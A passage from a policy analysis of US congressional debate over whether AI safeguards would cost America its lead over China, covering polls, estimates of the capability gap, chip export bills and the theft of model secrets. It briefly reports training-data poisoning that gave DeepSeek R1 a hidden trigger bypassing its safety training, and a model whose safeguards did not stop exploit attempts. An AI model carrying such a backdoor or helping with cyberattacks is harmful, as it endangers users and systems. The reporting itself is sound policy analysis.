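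At the 2025 hearing, the comparison with Europe came more from the chair, Cruz, than from the witness, Altman. Altman's written statement named neither China nor Europe, although it said that an American-led AI must prevail over "an authoritarian one". Cruz offered a choice between American entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe". Altman then said that Cruz had inspired him to depart from his script, talked about growing up with a computer in St Louis, and added, "I don't want to live in Europe either." Leach describes the reverse order, in which the witness makes the comparison first.

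A witness can also use a chair's example for a different purpose, as Smith did. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican whose questions the transcript prints under Cruz's name, asked whether other countries would write their own standards if the United States adopted none. Smith described a case of the Brussels effect, saying that most American companies of any size now follow European privacy rules at home because Europe had legislated on privacy twice and the United States had no national law. He had just warned against pre-approval, but he told Young "You must do something" to influence the rest of the world.

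Executives also make these arguments outside hearings, where no transcript shows who influenced whom. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page ad that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, placed in *The Washington Post* the day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The ad told the president that "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. Cruz may have got his framing from industry before he called a hearing.

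Leach cites an older example from privacy policy. The legal scholar Ari Waldman looked at more than fifteen Senate Commerce hearings between 2015 and 2020 and found that technology executives at every one defined privacy as individual control. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, adopted the same understanding. The agency may have had other reasons, but the case shows how a steady supply of industry witnesses can shape the terms of a debate as well as provide facts.

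### Whether the China argument moves the public

A researcher could test whether the race claim persuades people by randomly dividing a sample in half and asking everyone about the same AI rule, but telling only one half that the rule might let China take the lead. The difference in support between the halves would be the effect of the argument. Most available surveys are ordinary polls, which measure opinion after people have heard years of such claims.

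The polls suggest that mentioning China does not create a majority against rules. According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters in an April 2026 survey chose stricter AI rules when forced to choose, even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. The firm found much the same in a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats, but even with the trade-off in the question, more Republicans wanted it than opposed it.

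An argument can change many voters' minds and still leave a majority in favour of a rule. Suppose that 75 per cent of voters support a rule when nobody mentions China and 55 per cent support it when somebody does. The argument has lowered support by 20 points, but a poll that mentioned China to everyone would still show a majority in favour. If 2,299 people were split into two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points either way, so a sample that size could detect a large effect but might miss a small one.

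Wording and sponsorship affect the other results. TIME reported a 2024 poll in which 50 per cent of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23 per cent preferred to build as fast as possible to outpace China. The first option let respondents choose safety without giving anything up to China, and the sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, advocates caution in AI development. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a similar ranking from a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition representing artists whose work AI threatens.

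Questions about leadership alone get a different response. The title of RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* gives its main result, though RAND also notes that Americans made the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek the most downloaded app in both major app stores. Pew Research Center (2026) found in a survey that June that 43 per cent of US adults thought it extremely or very important for the country to lead the world in AI, while 22 per cent thought it not too important or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54 per cent called leadership important, against 34 per cent of Democrats. A Republican legislator who makes the race claim therefore has a more receptive party than a Democrat who makes it.

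Pew Research Center found that Americans were three times as likely to say that China was more advanced in AI as to say that the United States was, though many were unsure. The four executives at the 2025 hearing had all said that America was ahead in their own part of the industry. When a senator warns that China is close behind, many voters already believe that China is ahead. The warning may add little to what they believe, or it may persuade them because it confirms it.

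Randomised evidence is scarce. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report, describes a survey experiment on messages about a US–China AI arms race and concludes that anyone communicating the dangers of such a race has to explain the policy trade-offs. The experiment predates ChatGPT and dealt with the arms race itself, so it does not show how voters would weigh licensing or audits against Chinese progress.

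*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint design, a method that could test whether comparisons with rival countries persuade people. Respondents judge packages of rules whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support. A researcher could make the likely effect on a rival country one of the features. Across the seven countries studied, general support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and political ideology did not predict it. The ideology result pools all seven countries, so it could hide the partisan gap found in American polls.

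All of these surveys polled the general public. Legislators may respond differently, because they hear the argument from witnesses and party leaders and have to answer it publicly. The hearing records contain one possible sign that legislators were persuaded. In 2023 Graham, a Republican, proposed a licensing agency. In 2025 Schatz, a Democrat, told Cruz that he did not think anybody, even on his own side, was proposing European-style pre-approval. Democrats may have come to believe that licensing would cost the country its lead over China, or they may have dropped an idea that had no chance in a Republican Congress.

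## The argument that safeguards would let China win

Whether licensing would cost the United States its lead over China is a separate matter from whether legislators believe that it would. Speakers at hearings leave out most of the reasoning. Set out in full, the race claim has five premises:

1. The United States and China are in a contest whose winner gains a lasting advantage.
2. China is close enough behind for a delay to matter.
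3. Chinese developers work under lighter rules than American ones.
4. The safeguard in question would slow American developers materially.
5. The lost speed would cost more than the harm that the safeguard prevents.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines the idea that a country must give up oversight to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He says this idea assumes that a lead gained through speed will last, that rules slow development enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. He rejects all three assumptions, but his evidence against a lasting lead is much stronger than his evidence that rules slow development only a little.

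### A contest with a lasting prize

Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee in December 2025 that companies would build powerful AI during President Trump's term and that the leading country would shape the global order of the century (Chhabra, 2025). He cited a Politburo study session that April, at which Chinese leader Xi Jinping urged officials to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Chhabra concluded that the Chinese leadership was mobilising vast national resources to catch up with and surpass the United States.

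Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told the House Select Committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will speed up manufacturing, health care, research and government services. AGI is not their goal, according to Chan (2026). He pointed to the national "AI Plus" programme, to companies that give their models away so that developers everywhere adopt them, and to a push into robotics. He said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone.

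The two witnesses disagree more about motive than about the facts. Chhabra also said China was focused on adoption, and Chan acknowledged that Alibaba and DeepSeek talk about reaching AGI and that Beijing runs a programme like the Manhattan Project to make its own chips. Even the study session Chhabra cited fits both accounts, because its official headline included an instruction to officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications".

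Under Chan's account, the United States and China are still rivals, but the race argument applies to different safeguards. If Beijing mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals, a safety test for the most advanced American models would have little effect on that contest. A rule that slowed AI adoption in American hospitals would matter more.

In a passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, writes that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant respects remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost exclusively in the West. Many of its promoters stand to gain through investments or looser rules. In his view, the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

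Company lobbying gives this account some support. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained that state AI rules could hinder competitiveness and undermine national security. Google described a global competition and asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. *Against racing to AGI* (Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that OpenAI has also used the race with China to argue against limits on training with copyrighted material.

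But a claim can be true even when a company profits from it. Some people who believed in the race were not lobbying for lighter rules. President Biden's senior aides, for example, weighed every move by whether it would keep China from winning, according to journalists who spoke with them privately. Americans may also bring about a race by acting as if one exists. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and they warn the United States against provoking it into doing so.

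Whether the winner's lead would last is better documented. Supporters of the race claim say it would, because frontier models need enormous data centres, China cannot buy the best chips, and customers rarely leave software they have built their work around. Abiri replies that others have caught up quickly. On a public ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. During that period the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. He attributes the narrowing gap to falling costs, published models and researchers who change employers. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell about 280-fold in under two years.

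The best reply is that the past may be a poor guide. If AI systems begin to improve their successors, a lead of a few months could grow faster than a rival could catch up. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously but draw the opposite lesson. At most one side can win such a race, the winner might not be the United States, and both sides could lose control of what they build. Careless development is therefore most dangerous under the same assumption that makes a short lead most valuable.

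### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI published in 2026 range from almost none to about nine months, mostly because they measure different things. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a similar figure of about 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record. Stanford's figure for February 2025 was already below 3 per cent, so the newspaper probably used another measure.

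A legislator cannot tell from a 3 per cent difference in test scores how many months of delay the country can accept. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, converts scores into time. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, as if models were students and tasks were exam questions, and the probability that a model solves a task depends only on θ − δ. Evaluators can then estimate how long ago an American model first reached the ability of the newest Chinese model.

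CAISI (2026) used this method to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months. The model scored 96 per cent on a mathematics contest where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent, but on software tasks that CAISI had kept private it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 per cent. The gap between models shows less on easy or familiar tests than on new ones. CAISI is part of the American government and so works for one of the two competitors, though it committed to its set of tests before it saw the results.

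The research group Epoch AI reached a similar figure. On its index of general capability, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, unsettled these estimates. It beat the leading American models in tests of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the independent blogger scaling01, estimated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on an index dominated by everyday coding and office tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's broader index. American and British government testers found a wide gap in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the strongest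 American models averaged 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

All of these figures measure how long ago American developers reached the level that Chinese developers have reached now. A legislator who fears being overtaken needs to know how long Chinese developers will take to reach the current American level. The blogger's central estimates for matching Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, ran from about eight and a half to eleven months after its announcement, assuming past trends continue. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published in late November on the technology site Tom's Hardware, warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

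Most of this evidence fits a gap of roughly four to nine months between Chinese and American models in general capability, and a much smaller gap in some kinds of coding. These estimates cover only public models, and American companies have stronger ones they have not released. Bilirakis was therefore right that China is close. His conclusion doesn't follow as easily, because the race argument depends on a lead that is both under threat and worth keeping, and a small gap also suggests that leads in AI do not last.

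### Whether Chinese developers face lighter rules

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a strong model, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not.

China had regulated generative AI since August 2023. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to companies that offer the technology to the public in mainland China. These companies must register their algorithms with the authorities, complete security assessments and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". When Sacks wrote, no federal law required an American developer to take a comparable step before releasing a chatbot.

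Regulators held back at least one important product, the search company Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot, for about six months while they completed the assessment, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Abiri cites. But eleven companies had approval less than a month after the rules took effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The first applicants seem to have been delayed because the system was new, while later ones could pass through quickly. Abiri uses the Ernie Bot delay to show that Chinese rules are burdensome and the later approvals to show that oversight can be quick, and both can be true at different times.

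Defenders of the race claim can point out that Beijing softened these rules for the sake of competition. The 2023 draft would have required a licence for every service and made providers guarantee that output was true, but the final text dropped both requirements. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

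China also has the research exemption that Harshbarger raised at the House hearing. A Chinese laboratory can train and study a model without going through the process, and its duties begin when the public gets access. An American test before public release would apply at the same point. Requiring a licence before training would go further than the Chinese measures do, so the complaint about unequal rules has some merit against that proposal.

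China has added duties since 2023. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people and embed identifying data in the files. Online platforms have to check for these markings. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added a provision that supports AI research and makes general commitments on ethics and risk monitoring. In December 2025, the internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions.

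China's AI rules mainly govern what the public sees, and they do much less to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack. When UK AISI and CAISI told K3 to develop software exploits, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A witness can therefore fairly say that China requires less of its developers on dangerous capabilities, but cannot cite China as evidence that registration, labelling or government checks before release would burden only Americans.

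### How much a safeguard slows developers

Executives have told Congress that safeguards shift money and engineers from research to compliance, hold up products while officials review them, and push investors and staff to countries with fewer rules. This account is plausible, and Smith's objection to pre-approval and Bhargava's story about slow European auditors both fit it.

Abiri replies that well-designed rules can save time. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave the agency more money and set deadlines. Britain's financial regulator lets companies try out new products under its supervision, which cut the average wait for authorisation by 40 per cent. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from reduced by 58 per cent the time it needed to clear outside data for use in AI.

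None of these examples shows that an AI safeguard would take little time or money. The drug and finance figures compare a slow form of regulation with a faster one, and don't show how fast companies would move without any. IBM measured its own use of standards it had chosen to adopt. The FDA example even supports the other side, because a 9.9-month review would be longer than the average American lead in Epoch AI's index. Abiri also concedes that bad rules can be expensive. He cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

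The time AI tests take would be better evidence. The British and American testers published their preliminary findings on K3's hacking abilities one week after Moonshot AI announced the model. They ran only a small set of tests in one field, so a full review would take longer, but the example suggests it would take weeks, not the years that drug approval can take. American developers already do a good deal of testing, and the blogger scaling01 guesses that their more thorough safety work could add about a month to the measured gap with China. Since they already do this work, a law requiring it would slow them very little.

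Safeguards differ in how long they delay a model. Incident reports don't delay release because they come after it, and whistleblower protection doesn't affect the development schedule. A licensing agency with too few staff and no deadline could hold up a model for many months.

### Whether the lost speed costs more than the harm

In July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told senators that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. He also argued that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries with different values. On this view, dangerous AI is coming anyway, and the world will be safer if a democracy has it first.

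That is a serious argument against a long pause but a much weaker one against a short test, because a country can delay a release by a few weeks and still be first. Abiri objects that rivals get the same abilities a few months later, so the leading country accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit. Those risks, he says, are cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, then biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Rendall and colleagues emphasise the loss of control, which would harm Americans whichever country caused it.

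Abiri has a weaker answer to the problem of foreign models. A safeguard that binds only American developers cannot stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model. Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download and run K3, which completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. As freely available models improve, an American test prevents less harm, because attackers can use those models instead.

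For now the test would still be useful, because the newest dangerous abilities appear first in American models. K3 never achieved full control of a target in 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 of them on average. Testing American models therefore gives software companies and governments some months to prepare before others have the same tools. A witness from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, who had served on OpenAI's board, told a House subcommittee that the government has a national security interest both in protecting AI companies' secrets and in monitoring what they build. The witness thought the two did not need to conflict.

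Chhabra also testified that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If he is right, a month's delay for domestic testing matters less than China's ability to buy those chips and tools.

### A one-month test and a six-month lead

Suppose Congress required developers to give a government laboratory one month to test each frontier model before release, and American developers were six months ahead of Chinese ones, which is within the range Epoch AI found. Whether the lead would shrink, and by how much, depends on what other work stops during that month.

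| Effect of the test | Lead at the start | Lead after one year | Lead after two and a half years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces testing that companies already do | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Delays each release while work on the next model continues | 6 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| Delays each release and also holds up the next model | 6 months | 3.6 months | None |
| Delays each release while work continues, but China is closer | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |

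If researchers start on the next model while the laboratory tests the current one, every release comes a month late, but the lead falls only once, from six months to five. If work on the next model has to wait for the test, the lead keeps shrinking. American developers who normally finish a model every four months would take five, losing a month with each model. A six-month lead would disappear in 30 months if Chinese developers kept their pace.

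Whether a required test slows AI development depends on when the law requires companies to pass it. AI companies use their newest models to write code and run experiments, so a test required before internal use would delay the next model, while one required only before public release would not. The later test would protect people less, though, because a model can also cause harm inside the company that built it.

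Chinese rules matter less to this calculation than either side implies. The six-month lead already includes the time Chinese companies spend on registration and assessment, so a supporter of the test cannot subtract it again. Likewise, an opponent cannot count the month as a loss if American companies already spend it on testing. Chinese developers who learn from the output of American models would also have to wait longer for each new model, so the lead would shrink by less than a month.

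Not setting a deadline for the test would do more damage than the test itself. If the laboratory took a year, as the European auditors in Bhargava's account did, an American model would reach the public six months after its Chinese equivalent.

Whether it matters that a lead over China falls from six months to five depends on how the lead brings a benefit. If the whole benefit goes to the country that first reaches some level of capability, losing a month changes the winner only when China would otherwise have finished less than a month behind. The smallest estimate for K3, 1.2 months, is larger than that. If the benefit grows with the length of the lead, for example because the government uses the time to repair its computer systems, then each lost month reduces it, and legislators have to weigh that loss against the harm the safeguards would prevent.

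Suppose two senators agree about everything in China, and both believe that the test would lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The test is then worth a lost month if the disaster would be more than 100 times as bad as losing that month. If one senator thinks it would be 50 times as bad and the other thinks 200 times, the first should vote against the test and the second should vote for it. If attackers could do the same damage with a Chinese model that anyone can download, the test would lower the chance of disaster by much less than one point, and the second senator might have to vote against it too.

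## When rivalry with China is used to argue for rules

Legislators who want the United States to stay ahead of China can still support rules. In early 2026, members of Congress cited the race to argue for tighter limits on chip sales and a new duty on chipmakers, as well as for quicker permits and more coal.

Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* gives examples of lawmakers invoking competition over AI. In January, Brett Guthrie spoke of an "AI arms race with China" at a markup of a bill that would let the president waive some environmental requirements for refineries that process critical minerals, which chipmakers need. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican who wanted the United States to produce more coal, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that America was "on the precipice of losing the AI race" because China was building coal-fired power plants.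 Jake Ellzey, a Texas Republican, said that investing in energy for data centres would keep the country competitive.

Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, also said that America must lead the race. He then accused the Trump administration of "ceding our advantages" by allowing sales of some less advanced AI chips to China. He also promoted his own bill to restrict sales of the most advanced ones. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the committee, said that a bill requiring exported chips to have a way of verifying their location was about "winning the AI arms race".

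Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained in January that talk of the race had become commonplace and asked, "what strategies do we have?" Wanting to win the race does not by itself determine a strategy. Barr's conclusion follows only if a shortage of electricity is holding back American AI, and Meeks's only if a shortage of chips is holding back Chinese AI. Both can be true, so a member could consistently vote for both coal and chip limits.

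The two parties' leaders disagree more directly about chip sales. Stephan Lang, a former State Department official, told Roll Call that some policymakers want to stop China from developing the technology, while others want China to depend on American products. The administration has tried to do some of both. It has let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips in China while trying to stop the smuggling of better ones, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

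### What the chip bills would require

For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other "countries of concern". Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which the government licenses for China case by case. Congress would also have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The bill also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.

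The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. Two of the main suppliers are ASML, which is Dutch, and Tokyo Electron, which is Japanese. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to align their export controls with American ones. If they did not, the American rules would apply directly to their companies.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted an exported chip. One option is a timed signal, in which a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Another option is a periodic audit of the buyer's premises. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blogger's reading of the version the House committee approved, Rehman (2026) points out that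 a smuggler who expects an audit can move the evidence beforehand. The department would choose the method, so the bill's strength depends partly on officials.

Negotiators softened all three bills. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office republished, described the shorter ban on Blackwell sales. Faisal described the change to the MATCH Act.

| Bill | Who has to comply | How the text became milder |
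|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Sellers of advanced chips, such as Nvidia | An 18-month ban on Blackwell-class sales instead of two years |
| Chip Security Act | Companies that export advanced chips | Longer deadlines than in the May 2025 version, with up to a year to require location mechanisms |
| MATCH Act | Makers of chip equipment, including foreign ones | Companies may service restricted machines in China with American permission, instead of facing a complete ban |

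A fourth measure, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would offer incentives to whistleblowers who report illegal exports. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to Senator Mark Warner's office. A House committee had approved its own version 43 to 1 in April, the last action listed on FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The Chip Security Act has had sponsors from both parties since May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while Roll Call later reported a 42 to 0 vote. The committee also advanced versions of the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts.

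In July, senators put all three into a package of changes to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The bill then stalled until after the November elections. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the three measures. He had not signalled support before, according to Politico's report in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed.

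None of the three was law yet, because Congress had not passed the final defence bill. In August Semafor had reported that the White House opposed the chip measures. But Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures attached to it are much more likely to become law than an ordinary bill. If the defence bill did not pass before the new Congress met in January, the sponsors would have to start again.

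The timing suggests that smuggling cases did more than the idea of a race with China to win over the last holdouts. Supporters of chip limits were already citing China in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House backing, got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill, so the race argument does not explain why the measures advanced when they did. By December 2026, prosecutors had brought the Super Micro case, and Congress was investigating Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. At a hearing that began shortly after Scott's endorsement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and that Huang now said he was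 for it.

### Beall's second race

The House Select Committee on China held a hearing in June 2025 on why American AI must lead. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told members that the country was in two races. The first was against China for economic, military and political advantage. He called the second "humanity against time", because any country that develops superintelligence could lose control of it.

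A month of safety testing may be a loss in the first race, but it is a gain for everyone in the second if the testers learn how to keep a system under control. Chip limits can help in both races because slowing Chinese developers gives American developers time to test. They help in the second race only if the Americans use the time that way. A company that uses a longer lead to build a more powerful model sooner makes the danger worse.

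Beall wanted the government to protect American capabilities, promote American technology abroad and gather information about how soon AGI might arrive. He also suggested narrow talks with China on reducing some risks and verifying any agreement, while the two countries kept competing elsewhere. A legislator who saw only the first race would have little reason to support those talks.

Other speakers also combined the two races. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe". He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with laws that apply to people. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, called winning the race "necessary but not sufficient" and asked for tighter export controls and a stronger federal ability to test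 models. When Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about models that behave normally for months before a hidden trigger activates them, Clark estimated testing for such behaviour would take about a month.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether safety slows AI development. Clark answered that airbags and seat belts had helped carmakers sell more cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist on the panel, said that too much emphasis on safety could slow the United States down, and that he saw no similar debate in China. Neither supported his answer with measurements. Clark's example also somewhat supports regulation, because federal law eventually required airbags in every new car.

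### Copied models and stolen secrets

In April 2026 the same committee held a hearing on the theft of American AI. One witness was Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. His written testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), focused on distillation, or training one model on the output of another. He said Chinese developers open fraudulent accounts with an American company, send its model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic had counted more than 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to one Chinese company, MiniMax.

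Mahmood suggests that distillation may explain why Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones, since independent research would be unlikely to produce such a regular gap. The inference is weak because the seven-month average he cites from Epoch AI covers gaps of four to 14 months, and a developer who relied on published research would also tend to lag behind. He also concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

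A law against distillation would have to distinguish fraudulent customers from ordinary ones. American companies' terms of service forbid the campaigns Mahmood describes, but they want to allow some kinds of distillation. He recommended that the government develop standards with industry and assist companies that ask for help. None of the three chip bills deals with distillation, so passing them would leave the problem largely to the companies.

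In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking more than 2,000 pages of documents on the company's AI. Mahmood considers the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, more serious in some respects. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it.

The three chip bills would not restrict what agencies use, but members have also proposed keeping Chinese models out of federal agencies. At the June 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi promoted a bill to stop the government from using DeepSeek, citing the company's storage of data on Chinese servers. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own service, but an agency could download the model and run it on government computers. Mahmood's testimony contains a better reason for a ban. A lone Western researcher planted text in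 public code repositories, DeepSeek trained on it, and its R1 model acquired a hidden trigger that bypassed its safety training. An agency would struggle to find such a trigger. American models also learn from public text, though, so the same risk is a reason to test them too.

### Who has to comply

Under the AI Overwatch Act, Nvidia would lose possible sales and Chinese developers would lose access to chips, while American developers could train models as before. A compulsory safety test or a liability rule would instead burden American developers and leave Chinese developers unaffected, except where Chinese companies sell in the United States. A legislator who cares only about how far America leads China can therefore consistently support chip limits and oppose domestic safeguards.

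In December, Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, distinguished between regulating AI generally and keeping American AI from China's military. She said that she wanted to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and would fight for it in the next Congress. But she added that, whatever people thought of AI regulation generally, she had not met one American who wanted China's military to use American AI (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The 42 votes for the Chip Security Act therefore do not show support for safety testing.

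Some measures meant to restrict China also bind American companies. A law requiring developers to guard their model weights would cost those companies money, but it would keep powerful models from criminals as well as from Chinese spies. Identity checks to prevent distillation would burden the American company that runs them and its honest customers. Limits on remote access would require cloud companies to know who is using their chips.

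Security rules can also reduce the supply of researchers. Mahmood cites a finding that about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China, and treats their exposure to pressure from Chinese intelligence as a major risk. Krishnamoorthi told the June 2025 hearing that 70 per cent of America's AI researchers were born or educated abroad and that the country should not deport people it depends on. A rule that excluded many of these researchers might protect secrets but also shorten the American lead.

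### The industry's reply

Industry groups oppose the chip bills with their own argument about the AI race. In September 2026, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. They argued that even the impression of growing government control over American technology would make foreign buyers distrust it. Roll Call noted that Anthropic was an exception among the major AI companies. Anthropic does not sell chips, and it competes with Chinese developers who need them.

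The bill's sponsors, like the industry, want American products to be widely used abroad. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), opens with the statement that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide. The two sides disagree about whether location checks would drive buyers away. Nvidia weakened the industry's case in the week of the Senate hearing, when it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt its tracking software.

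The direct cost to Nvidia of a Blackwell ban looks small. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and H200 sales there made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia said the H200 licences granted in May had attracted little interest, which also makes it less likely that selling older chips will keep China dependent. Some demand remains, since Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips in China brought in $2.4 billion in its latest quarter, according to Faisal.

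ASML has more to lose, since it expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. The Dutch government has objected to the MATCH Act on its behalf. If the United States imposed the controls without Dutch agreement, a European company would bear much of the cost of protecting the American lead.

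## The argument that regulation made Europe fall behind

Members of Congress who want to limit chip sales to China treat Europe as a reluctant ally, while those who oppose safeguards at home more often treat it as a warning. These opponents argue that Europe lags in technology, that regulation is a main cause, that the GDPR proves this, and that the AI rule under discussion resembles the GDPR. All four claims must be true for Europe's experience to count against a particular safeguard.

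The claim about the GDPR has to be judged by studies that compare firms before and after the law applied. The other three claims need different evidence, and legislators have mostly offered single figures: two on the size of the American and European economies, and one each on the cost of the AI Act, spending on compliance and GDPR fines. Each figure matches real data, but none measures a law's effect on a technology sector.

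### What Europe lags in

Europe is behind in building technology companies and AI models. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told the House subcommittee in May 2025 that the United States had produced 40 state-of-the-art foundation models (large models on which others build products) in 2024, compared with 15 for China and three for Europe. In *The Tech Industry Is Huge—and Europe's Share of It Is Very Small*, a Wall Street Journal article, Fairless and Luhnow (2025) wrote that Apple was worth more than the entire German stock market. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, according to a summary of the article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, although Europe accounted for 21 per cent of world output.

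Heather also wrongly said that Europe "doesn't have any private investment". Marc Bhargava, the venture capitalist on the same panel, had already told members that his firm had invested in Mistral, which he called Europe's leading AI company.

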